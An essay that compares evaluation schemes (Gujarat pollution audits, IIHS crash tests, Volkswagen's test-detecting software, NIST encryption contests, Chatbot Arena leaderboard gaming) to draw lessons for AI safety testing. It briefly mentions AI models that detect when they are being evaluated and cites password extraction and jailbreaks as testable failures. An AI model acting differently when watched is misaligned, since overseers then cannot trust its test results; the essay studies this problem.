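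Two comparisons give some clues about the effects of the scheme's separate parts. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began, with no such jump at other plants. Backchecks may also have had an effect of their own. When the researchers started backchecking plants outside the scheme, auditors who had just been backchecked at one of those plants reported more accurately at others. Neither comparison is randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

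The accuracy bonus made auditors' pay depend on their rank, so they were still competing in the second year, but to match an independent measurement rather than to please a client. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms both before and during the experiment, so the reports probably improved because the firms were competing for something different and the plants could no longer choose their auditors.

An AI regulator could copy much of this by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from fees collected from all developers, and having a second team rerun a random sample of their tests. If the developer grants access, rerunning a test on a stored version of a model should be easier than remeasuring emissions at a factory, where they change daily.

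But a backcheck shows only whether the evaluator reported the result truthfully. The auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat used the same standard methods to measure a known list of pollutants, and the law set a limit for each. Rerunning a poor safety test doesn't improve it, and paying evaluators to match a second team's results might discourage them from trying a new method that could find something the other team missed.

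The same reforms might also achieve less in a market with better evaluators, because Gujarat's old audits were so unreliable that they left a lot of room for improvement. The experiment was too short to show whether backcheckers would eventually collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but call these numbers far from definitive.

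### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, predetermined fees and backchecks in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the assignment, and plants pay a fixed price.

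Backchecks have fared worse. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. As of 2019, however, officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone back to the plants. They gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed.

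This omission is serious because random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the plant can still offer a bribe to the one it gets, and without backchecks the auditor runs little risk in accepting. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on the accuracy of Gujarat's audits since 2015, so the 80% fall in false reports, which the experiment found with the full package, may not apply to the reform that Gujarat kept.

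The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court-ordered audits to build on.

In August 2025 the national government issued Environment Audit Rules. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest. But Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue later. Pollution boards can hire the auditors for inspections, but companies can also hire them to check their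 own compliance.

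## Crash tests that carmakers knew in advance

American carmakers compete for safety ratings from two bodies that they don't hire. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a government agency, gives cars up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that car insurers fund, rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to the models that do best. Insurers pay out after crashes, so they have a reason to want tests that make cars safer.

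Carmakers can't replace a strict rater with a lenient one, as bond issuers can, but they know in advance how IIHS will stage each crash and can design their cars to do well in it.

### A crash that hits only the corner

By 2012 virtually every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's main frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or another vehicle. The impact largely bypasses the structure that absorbs the energy of a head-on crash.

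IIHS therefore added a test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable and four marginal, according to Claims Journal (2012). The other four, including an Audi and a Mercedes, were rated poor.

Carmakers responded quickly. By the middle of 2016, 13 manufacturers had structurally changed 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that all the early redesigns reinforced the compartment where people sit, and a third added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, away from it. In eight models that IIHS tested before and after the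 changes, the wreckage pushed 6 to 45 cm less far into the compartment.

In three cases, however, the risk of injury went up. A stiffer car stops more abruptly, and a car that glances off the barrier throws the driver sideways. These carmakers had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough. If IIHS had measured only how far the structure caved in, all three redesigns would have looked like improvements. IIHS also measures the forces on a dummy in the driver's seat, which makes it harder for carmakers to do well without protecting the driver.

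### The other side of the car

In 2016 IIHS published results from repeating this test on the passenger's side. Of seven small SUVs with a good rating on the driver's side, only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Passenger side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structural performance |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical structural performance |
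| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion, though both sides looked the same |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion, though both sides looked the same |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Much more intrusion, with a visible difference in structure |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Much more intrusion, with a visible difference in structure |

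In the passenger-side test, the RAV4's structure came 13 inches further into the compartment than in the driver-side test, and its door opened. IIHS's engineers could see the difference between the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue after removing the bumper covers. They think Mazda and Subaru probably also strengthened only the driver's side, with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal that nobody could see. So four of the seven cars had probably been built for IIHS's driver-side test. The Encore fell short because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

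IIHS is partly responsible for this, because it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. That order was sensible, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

A smaller comparison suggests that the choice of test explains the lopsided designs. IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of two models, the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well enough for a good rating, although the RAV4 protected only the driver in the small overlap test. Testers in countries where the driver sits on the right crash cars on that side, so a carmaker that sells the same model around the world has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it ran it on the left.

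IIHS had found something similar a year earlier in the Ford F-150, the best-selling vehicle in the country. IIHS normally tests only a model's most popular body style, which for the F-150 was the crew cab, with four full doors. The crew cab earned a "good" rating. When people questioned whether the smaller extended cab would do as well, IIHS (2015) tested that too and rated it "marginal". Ford had added parts to the front frame of the crew cab but not the extended cab. A Ford spokesman told Autoblog (2015) that the company had started with the crew cab because it made up 83% of the truck's retail sales, and that the two versions offered similar protection.

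NHTSA had given every version of the truck five stars for frontal protection. Its frontal test, a head-on crash, did not reveal the difference between the versions. The second rating body was useful here because it used a different method.

IIHS's *Tough test for pickups* (2016) reports that Ford strengthened the extended cab for the next model year, and that the strengthened cab earned a good rating. IIHS also began testing two versions of every large pickup. Chevrolet's and Toyota's extended cabs did better than their crew cabs, the reverse of Ford's result, so a difference between versions does not by itself show that a carmaker designed for the test.

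### How quickly the gap closed

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017, 16 months after it had reported the problem. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had the weak structure that IIHS had found in some of the small SUVs, and the remaining problems were mostly with airbags. Midsize cars are an imperfect comparison for small SUVs, but Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in a later round.

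Other vehicles took longer to improve. In March 2019, five of the 11 pickups IIHS had rated were marginal on the passenger side and one was poor, according to FenderBender's *Pickup Trucks Receive Poor Ratings in Crash Tests* (2019). IIHS meanwhile tightened its award rules. For 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the higher of its two awards. Claims Journal (2020) reports that by 2020 a car needed a good rating to win either. By March 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

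Some of the ratings are based on crash tests that carmakers ran themselves. A carmaker that expected an acceptable or good passenger-side result could send IIHS the video and data from its own test, which let IIHS rate more cars than it had time to crash. IIHS also ran occasional audit tests, similar to the backchecks in Gujarat.

### Fewer deaths on the road

Carmakers who strengthened the driver's side to do well in a test also seem to have saved lives. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% difference could be due to chance.

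Those percentages cover all frontal crashes, because the federal databases don't identify the ones that hit only a corner. The effect in corner crashes is probably much larger. If they caused a quarter of the deaths in frontal crashes, and the redesigns helped in no other kind of crash, a 12% reduction overall would mean a reduction of nearly half in corner crashes (0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48).

Teoh and Monfort controlled for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Cars with good ratings may also have been newer, or safer in other ways that these controls miss. Both researchers work for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. Still, there is similar evidence for the older 40% test. HLDI, IIHS's sister organisation that studies insurance claims, cites an analysis of 14 years of crashes which found that drivers of cars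 rated good in that test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

A test that every car passes no longer helps buyers choose or gives carmakers a reason to improve. When IIHS introduced its side-impact test in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating. Eventually almost all did, and IIHS then made the test harder. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that only one of 20 small SUVs earned a good rating in the new version, though all 20 had one in the old. This is weaker evidence that carmakers designed narrowly for the old test than the passenger-side crashes were, because a sound car may also do badly in a more violent crash, and the passenger-side test was no harder than the driver-side one.

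### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American carmakers and importers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars meet federal emission limits. The official test runs the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised this test and fully activated the emission controls only during it.

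The researchers exposed this cheat without looking for one. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ICCT hoped to show European legislators that the cleaner diesels sold in the United States proved low emissions were feasible. The ICCT paid the team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure three cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

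The team drove the cars around California in spring 2013 with portable equipment that measured their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which can trigger asthma attacks. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route. Yet in the laboratory of the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat less than half.

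Simple explanations did not fit the results. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the team had checked its portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments on the Passat. Cold engines pollute more, but the engines were warm on the road. One route included part of the Los Angeles course that regulators had used to develop the official test in the 1970s.

Even so, it took well over a year to get an admission:

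- **May 2014:** The team delivered its report, which made no accusation and limited its conclusions to the three cars. CARB and the EPA began to investigate.
- **December 2014:** Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. Angry Bear, a blog that summarises CARB's later letter to the company, puts it at about 500,000 cars and says that it lowered emissions only somewhat.
- **September 2015:** After the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted to the software. The EPA's notice of violation covered roughly 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the limit, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports.
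- **November 2015:** A second notice covered larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final total of about 590,000 vehicles.
- **January 2017:** Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

### Repeating a test and changing it

CARB's laboratory ran the official test twice on the Jetta and three times on the Passat, and the results barely varied. More runs would have produced more clean results. Measuring the same chimney again was enough to expose the problem in Gujarat because auditors there were misreporting its emissions, but CARB's laboratory reported its readings correctly and the cars behaved differently during the test. Repeating the driver-side crash test would not have revealed the RAV4's weak passenger side either.

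Changing the test conditions can reveal such problems, but the results need careful interpretation. The BMW emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly route, but nobody found software like Volkswagen's in it as a result of this study. The Passat stayed within the limit at a steady speed on flat highway. Fuel use also depends heavily on where people drive. Thompson and colleagues measured 45 miles per gallon on the highway and 30 in town for the Jetta, and 44 on the highway and 27 in town for the Passat. An official fuel figure will be wrong for many drivers even if the carmaker is honest.

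Volkswagen was caught because its cars polluted heavily in driving much like the official test. Toyota's RAV4 protected the driver in any crash that resembled the IIHS test, whether or not IIHS staged it, and failed only when the crash was on the other side. To tell a narrow design from one that detects the test, a tester should keep the task as similar as possible and remove the signs that it is a test. The same distinction matters for AI models that detect when they are being evaluated.

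Regulators adopted this approach after the admission. The EPA told carmakers it would screen for such software, and CARB (2015) used unusual driving patterns to find the same behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. Carder and colleagues suggested adding "surprise" patterns to the official test or updating the test periodically.

IIHS could announce its new test without weakening it because a car has only two front corners, and a carmaker that prepares for crashes at both has done what IIHS wanted. Drivers use their cars in too many ways for a regulator to list, so if a regulator had published another driving pattern, Volkswagen could have made its cars recognise that one too.

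## Open contests to choose encryption standards

Since the late 1990s, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has chosen encryption standards through open contests. It invites proposals from the public, publishes every design, lets anyone attack them, and narrows the field over several rounds. The proposals compete with each other, and most of the people who test them are outsiders whom nobody appointed. IIHS told carmakers how it would stage its crash, so they could build for it. The designer of an encryption method gets no such notice, because anyone may attack the method in any way they like, and a single good attack can rule it out.

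Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the whole method and lacks only the key. An encryption method should therefore stay secure after its design is published, whereas publishing the items of a safety test makes the test easier to game.

### The AES contest

IBM designed NIST's older standard, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Neither explained some of the design choices, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness for years. In 1997, NIST started an open contest for a replacement. It considered fifteen designs, narrowed them to five, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. That design became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now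 protects much of the world's internet traffic. Nobody has published a practical attack on it in the quarter-century since. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic improved an attack on AES with the help of an AI model, but only against a deliberately weakened version, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

NIST has also adopted methods without a contest, including Dual EC DRBG, a way of generating random numbers. Cryptographers pointed out that whoever picked its constants could have kept a back door, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done so. NIST withdrew the method, and its advisory committee urged the agency to develop standards through open competitions where appropriate.

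### From 82 proposals to three standards

If anyone builds a large quantum computer, it would break the public-key methods that let strangers set up a secure connection or sign a document online. In December 2016 NIST asked for "post-quantum" replacements that would resist such machines. *Status Report on the Third Round* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers up to July 2022.

| Date | Stage | Proposals |
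|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted for the first round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | Chosen as future standards | 4 |
| July 2022 | Sent to a fourth round | 4 |

The finalists were the designs NIST thought most likely to be ready soon. The alternates included slower designs that NIST trusted and faster ones that needed more analysis. Teams could make small changes between rounds, and NIST then posted the new versions so the public could attack them again. NIST ranked security above speed and cost.

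In August 2024 NIST published three of the four chosen methods as finished standards. Kyber, which sets up shared keys, became ML-KEM, and the signature methods Dilithium and SPHINCS+ became ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The fourth, Falcon, was still a draft in August 2026 (Encryption Consulting, 2026). In March 2025 NIST picked HQC from the fourth round as a backup for Kyber, but it didn't expect to finish that standard until 2027.

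### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2022, researchers broke two proposals that had survived years of public review. One was Rainbow, a digital signature method and one of the three signature finalists. Its designers had published it in 2005, and it had been in the contest for more than four years when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, broke it in February 2022.

IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* reports that Beullens broke the second-round version of Rainbow, at its lowest security level, in 53 hours on a laptop. Experts had believed this would take at least 2¹²⁸ operations, more than a billion computers could have finished if each had done a billion operations a second since the beginning of the universe. Larger keys could have repaired Rainbow, but it would have lost much of its efficiency, and NIST dropped it that July.

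A warning had come in 2020, when Beullens published weaker attacks that cut the estimated computation needed to break third-round Rainbow by a factor of about a million at the lowest security level. Rainbow stayed in the contest, as most proposals do after a partial attack.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, lasted even longer in the contest, though NIST never made it a finalist. Its underlying protocol had been public since 2011, and NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022, as Castryck and Decru (2023) recounted in a conference talk. The same two researchers, from KU Leuven in Belgium, posted a paper that broke SIKE 25 days later, on 30 July.

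*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, by Castryck and Decru, describes a program that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about 62 minutes on a single core of an ordinary processor. The strongest level took 20 hours and 37 minutes. The attack's main tool is a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani proved in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the SIDH protocol. Just before posting the paper, Castryck and Decru learned that two other researchers were pursuing related ideas. The flaw would probably have come out soon anyway, but could easily have stayed hidden for several more years if nobody had thought of Kani's theorem.

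The breaks of Rainbow and SIKE did not affect the four methods that NIST had chosen, because those rest on different mathematics. Few people depended on either broken method, so the failures did almost no harm to the public, though they were a serious setback for the designers.

### Who attacks, and who pays

A cryptographer who breaks a well-known proposal gains recognition, whereas a credit rating agency that gives a harsh rating may lose its client. Beullens's paper won an award for early-career researchers at Crypto, one of the field's main conferences. Most attackers work for universities and companies with no stake in the proposal they attack.

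Some evaluators do have a stake in a rival method. Beullens had helped design LUOV, another signature method in the contest. In 2019, a group that included one of Rainbow's designers had successfully attacked LUOV. Rivals have good reason to exaggerate a flaw, but exaggerating doesn't help them if others can test the claim.

Money from proposers played a small part in SIKE's evaluation. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, offered $50,000 to anyone who solved a scaled-down version of it. Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC* reports that the attack made Castryck and Decru eligible for the reward. This differs from an issuer paying for a rating because Microsoft had fixed the problem beforehand, would pay only someone who solved it, and couldn't choose a more lenient attacker or suppress the result.

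NIST has also made it hard to select only the favourable reports. On its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page for the current signature contest, it promises to post all relevant comments on each proposal in full. Five attackers who all publish therefore provide better evidence than one, and a proposal's designers gain nothing from four failed attacks if the fifth succeeds.

The designers also can't easily game the contest. They choose keys long enough to resist every published attack, but that earns them no credit if someone invents a new attack that breaks their scheme, as happened to Rainbow.

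### A verdict anyone can check

Finding the attack on SIKE took an insight that specialists had missed for 11 years, but checking it took an afternoon. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, one public and one secret, and give the attack program only the public one. If the program returns the secret key, the attack works. The checker doesn't have to follow the mathematics or trust the people who wrote the program.

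On 1 August, two days after Castryck and Decru's paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) prepared a live demonstration, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, that would solve Microsoft's $50,000 problem in under five minutes on one processor core. Castryck and Decru had written their program for Magma, a commercial mathematics package, so the security firm NCC Group described how to implement the attack in SageMath, which is free, for people without a Magma licence.

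Checking that a key recovery works doesn't require a visit or a trusted inspector, as the backchecks in Gujarat did, so NIST can leave most of the testing to strangers and rival entrants.

NIST still decides which designs advance, and it can rarely do so on the basis of a working attack alone. It has to judge partial attacks, compare speeds, and guess which mathematical problems will stay hard. Daniel Apon, a former NIST employee, wrote on the agency's public forum in May 2026 that the research community does the analysis and NIST adjudicates.

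### The signature contest and HAWK

Three of the four methods that NIST chose in 2022 rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A breakthrough in solving these problems could weaken all three at once. NIST therefore opened a second contest in 2022, this one for digital signatures, mainly to find methods based on other mathematics. Fourteen of the 40 original candidates survived the first cut in October 2024, and nine reached the third round in May 2026 (The Quantum Insider, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round*, 2026). NIST expects the third round to take about two years (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

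Four of the nine belong to the same mathematical family as Rainbow, and attackers have kept working on that family. Heiser (2025), in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, pointed to a recent attack that significantly affected two of them, MAYO and SNOVA. NIST kept both, but a cryptographer in the discussion of its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted its report as saying that it is unlikely to standardise any of the four without a further round. In the same report, NIST warned that HAWK, a lattice method, relied on "relatively novel security assumptions" that needed more study.

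Just under eleven weeks later, on 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK that one of its researchers had developed with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that recovering a HAWK key is not much harder than solving a standard lattice problem of about half the expected size. Samaa TV reports that the model worked for about 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing.

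The attack was practical only against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge. It cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256 from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions became weaker but still could not be broken in practice. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored the lost security, but would have made HAWK less efficient than existing signature methods.

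HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their proposal the next day, about 17 hours after the announcement according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Qtonic Quantum also reports that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, but the timing of that check is uncertain because The Hacker News (2026) found no replies in the public thread when it looked. The 17 hours don't include the time HAWK's designers spent helping Anthropic verify the attack before the announcement.

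Anthropic sells AI models and benefits when one of them does something impressive, which would be a reason to distrust its own assessment of how capable or safe Claude is. This conflict of interest matters much less for the attack on HAWK, because the people with the most to lose from the attack checked it and agreed.

### Surviving attack is not proof

The 15 designs in the third round had come through two and a half years of public attack, and NIST had picked them over two rounds as the best of 69. Within the next 25 months, attacks that needed little computing power broke at least two of the 15 (13%), Rainbow and SIKE.

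A design's survival is stronger evidence of its security when people have tried harder to break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of new designs have a fatal flaw. If specialists have a 20% chance of finding such a flaw each year, a design that survives five years still has about a 12% chance of being flawed. If few people look and the yearly chance is 5%, the figure is 25%, even though the developers of either design could claim five years of public scrutiny.

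Few people can attack these designs, and 69 proposals arrived at once. Narrowing the field lets these specialists concentrate on fewer designs, but NIST makes its first cuts when it knows least, and nobody has much reason to keep studying the designs it drops. Which designs get close study also depends on what the specialists happen to know. The same researcher found both the 2020 and the 2022 attacks on Rainbow, and the attack on SIKE needed a theorem from a branch of mathematics that few code-breakers knew well.

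AI models may make this kind of attention less scarce. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the HAWK attack was significant because it combined existing methods that researchers had not connected before. If $100,000 of computing can find such combinations, NIST could have every remaining proposal searched the same way for less than the cost of a small research group. A search that finds nothing would be weak evidence of security, though, until someone measures how often these models miss real flaws.

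Researchers also continue to find attacks after a contest ends. In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two adopted standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sees no real-world risk to today's security. If a real risk emerges, users will have to replace a standard already built into their software, which is much harder than dropping a candidate during the contest.

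### Broken ciphers and unsafe models

Before entrants submitted anything, NIST told them what would count as a break. It gave formal definitions of security for encryption and signatures, and set five levels of strength. Even the damage to HAWK, whose full-size versions nobody can break in practice, caused little argument because both sides could measure it on the same scale.

AI safety has no such scale. Suppose a tester persuades a chatbot to explain how a toxin works. Whether this is a failure depends on how much detail the answer contains, whether a textbook has the same information, and who is likely to ask. The chatbot may also refuse the next time, because most models choose their words partly at random or because the developer has changed the model. A developer that doesn't like the finding can dispute any of these points. SIKE's designers couldn't dispute the attack on their scheme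 in this way, because the program returned the key.

Publishing attacks is also riskier for chatbots than for encryption candidates. The program that broke SIKE endangered almost nobody, but a reliable way of getting weapons instructions from a chatbot could help criminals until the developer fixes it, and some flaws have no quick fix. Outsiders usually can't examine a chatbot's internal workings, whereas NIST requires every contest entrant to publish the complete design.

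Some AI failures are almost as easy to verify as a broken cipher. If a developer puts a password in a model's instructions and tells the model to keep it secret, anyone who extracts the password can prove it. If a model writes a program to break into a test server, running the program shows whether it works. For failures like these, developers could copy much of NIST's arrangement by publishing a definition of success, storing a copy of the model for outsiders to attack, and promising to post every confirmed break. But prize contests against AI models often include harder cases, such as harmful advice, where someone has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

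## Public leaderboards for language models

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Developers compete for high scores on the site. Arena relies on the opinions of many people because no program can show that one answer is better than another.

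For most of its history, Arena has measured how much people like a model's answers, which isn't safety evidence. It is still useful here because outsiders have closely studied how developers behave when a public ranking matters to them.

### From votes to scores

On Arena, a user types a question and two unnamed models answer it. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then sees the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

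Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a strength, π, so that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three votes in four. Arena reports strengths on a scale like Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes and a lead of 10 points only about 51%. Arena's method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common and the kinds of questions don't change much.

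### Meta's 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena under code names, see their scores privately, and publish only the one they liked best. Between January and March 2025, it traced 27 such variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Reka, a small developer, had one, and university labs had none.

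The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Arena said in a statement (quoted in Willison 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download to the leaderboard.

### The best of 27 equal models

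A developer can gain from private testing even if none of its variants is better than the others. Suppose all 27 variants have a true score of 1,200. Each measured score will be a little too high or too low, because only some users vote on each variant. If these errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above 1,200.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in points, if the standard error is 10 |
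|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A developer that picks the best of 27 scores would publish about 1,220 for a model whose true score is 1,200. An issuer that shops for the best credit rating benefits in the same way, but it seldom has that many ratings to choose from.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the copies. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

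LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't really differ. That is true, but choosing the higher score is misleading because the difference is only noise. At this level of noise, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, which is enough to move a model up several places where scores are close together.

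LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but they report inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. For luck alone to add 100 points to the best of 10 variants, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, six times what the experiment with identical copies suggests.

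LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high.

The error also shrinks as new users vote on the released model. If Arena keeps the old votes in the average, an equal number of new votes should halve the error. But by then the developer may already have announced the model's rank.

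### When the variants really differ

When a developer tests 27 models, they are rarely identical. If one variant is better than the others, private testing helps the developer find it, which LMArena considers part of a benchmark's purpose. If the developer then releases that variant, the published score mostly reflects its quality. But a developer that enters many variants can outrank a developer that enters only one, even if the second developer's models are generally better.

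The winning variant is also the one that best suits Arena's users, who are not typical of everyone who uses AI. Singh and colleagues point out that many are software developers, and that one set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Developers can also train on what these users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data from Arena's contests and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while no Reka model took part in more than 3.3% on any day.

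To measure how much the data helps, they trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. With 30% Arena data the model won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

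LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation across existing models may not hold for a model just trained on this kind of question.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it measures how well a model pleases Arena's users, a model that learns to please them has improved, and LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when its data helps models do this. But the ranking misleads buyers who take it as a guide to general quality. MMLU scores don't settle the question, because a model can become much better in conversation without learning more facts.

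### Was private testing a secret?

LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as its system could handle. Willison (2024) quoted the part about anonymous testing that April. But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow everyone to test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier version had left this unclear. Small developers may not have known they could test multiple variants, as Meta did.

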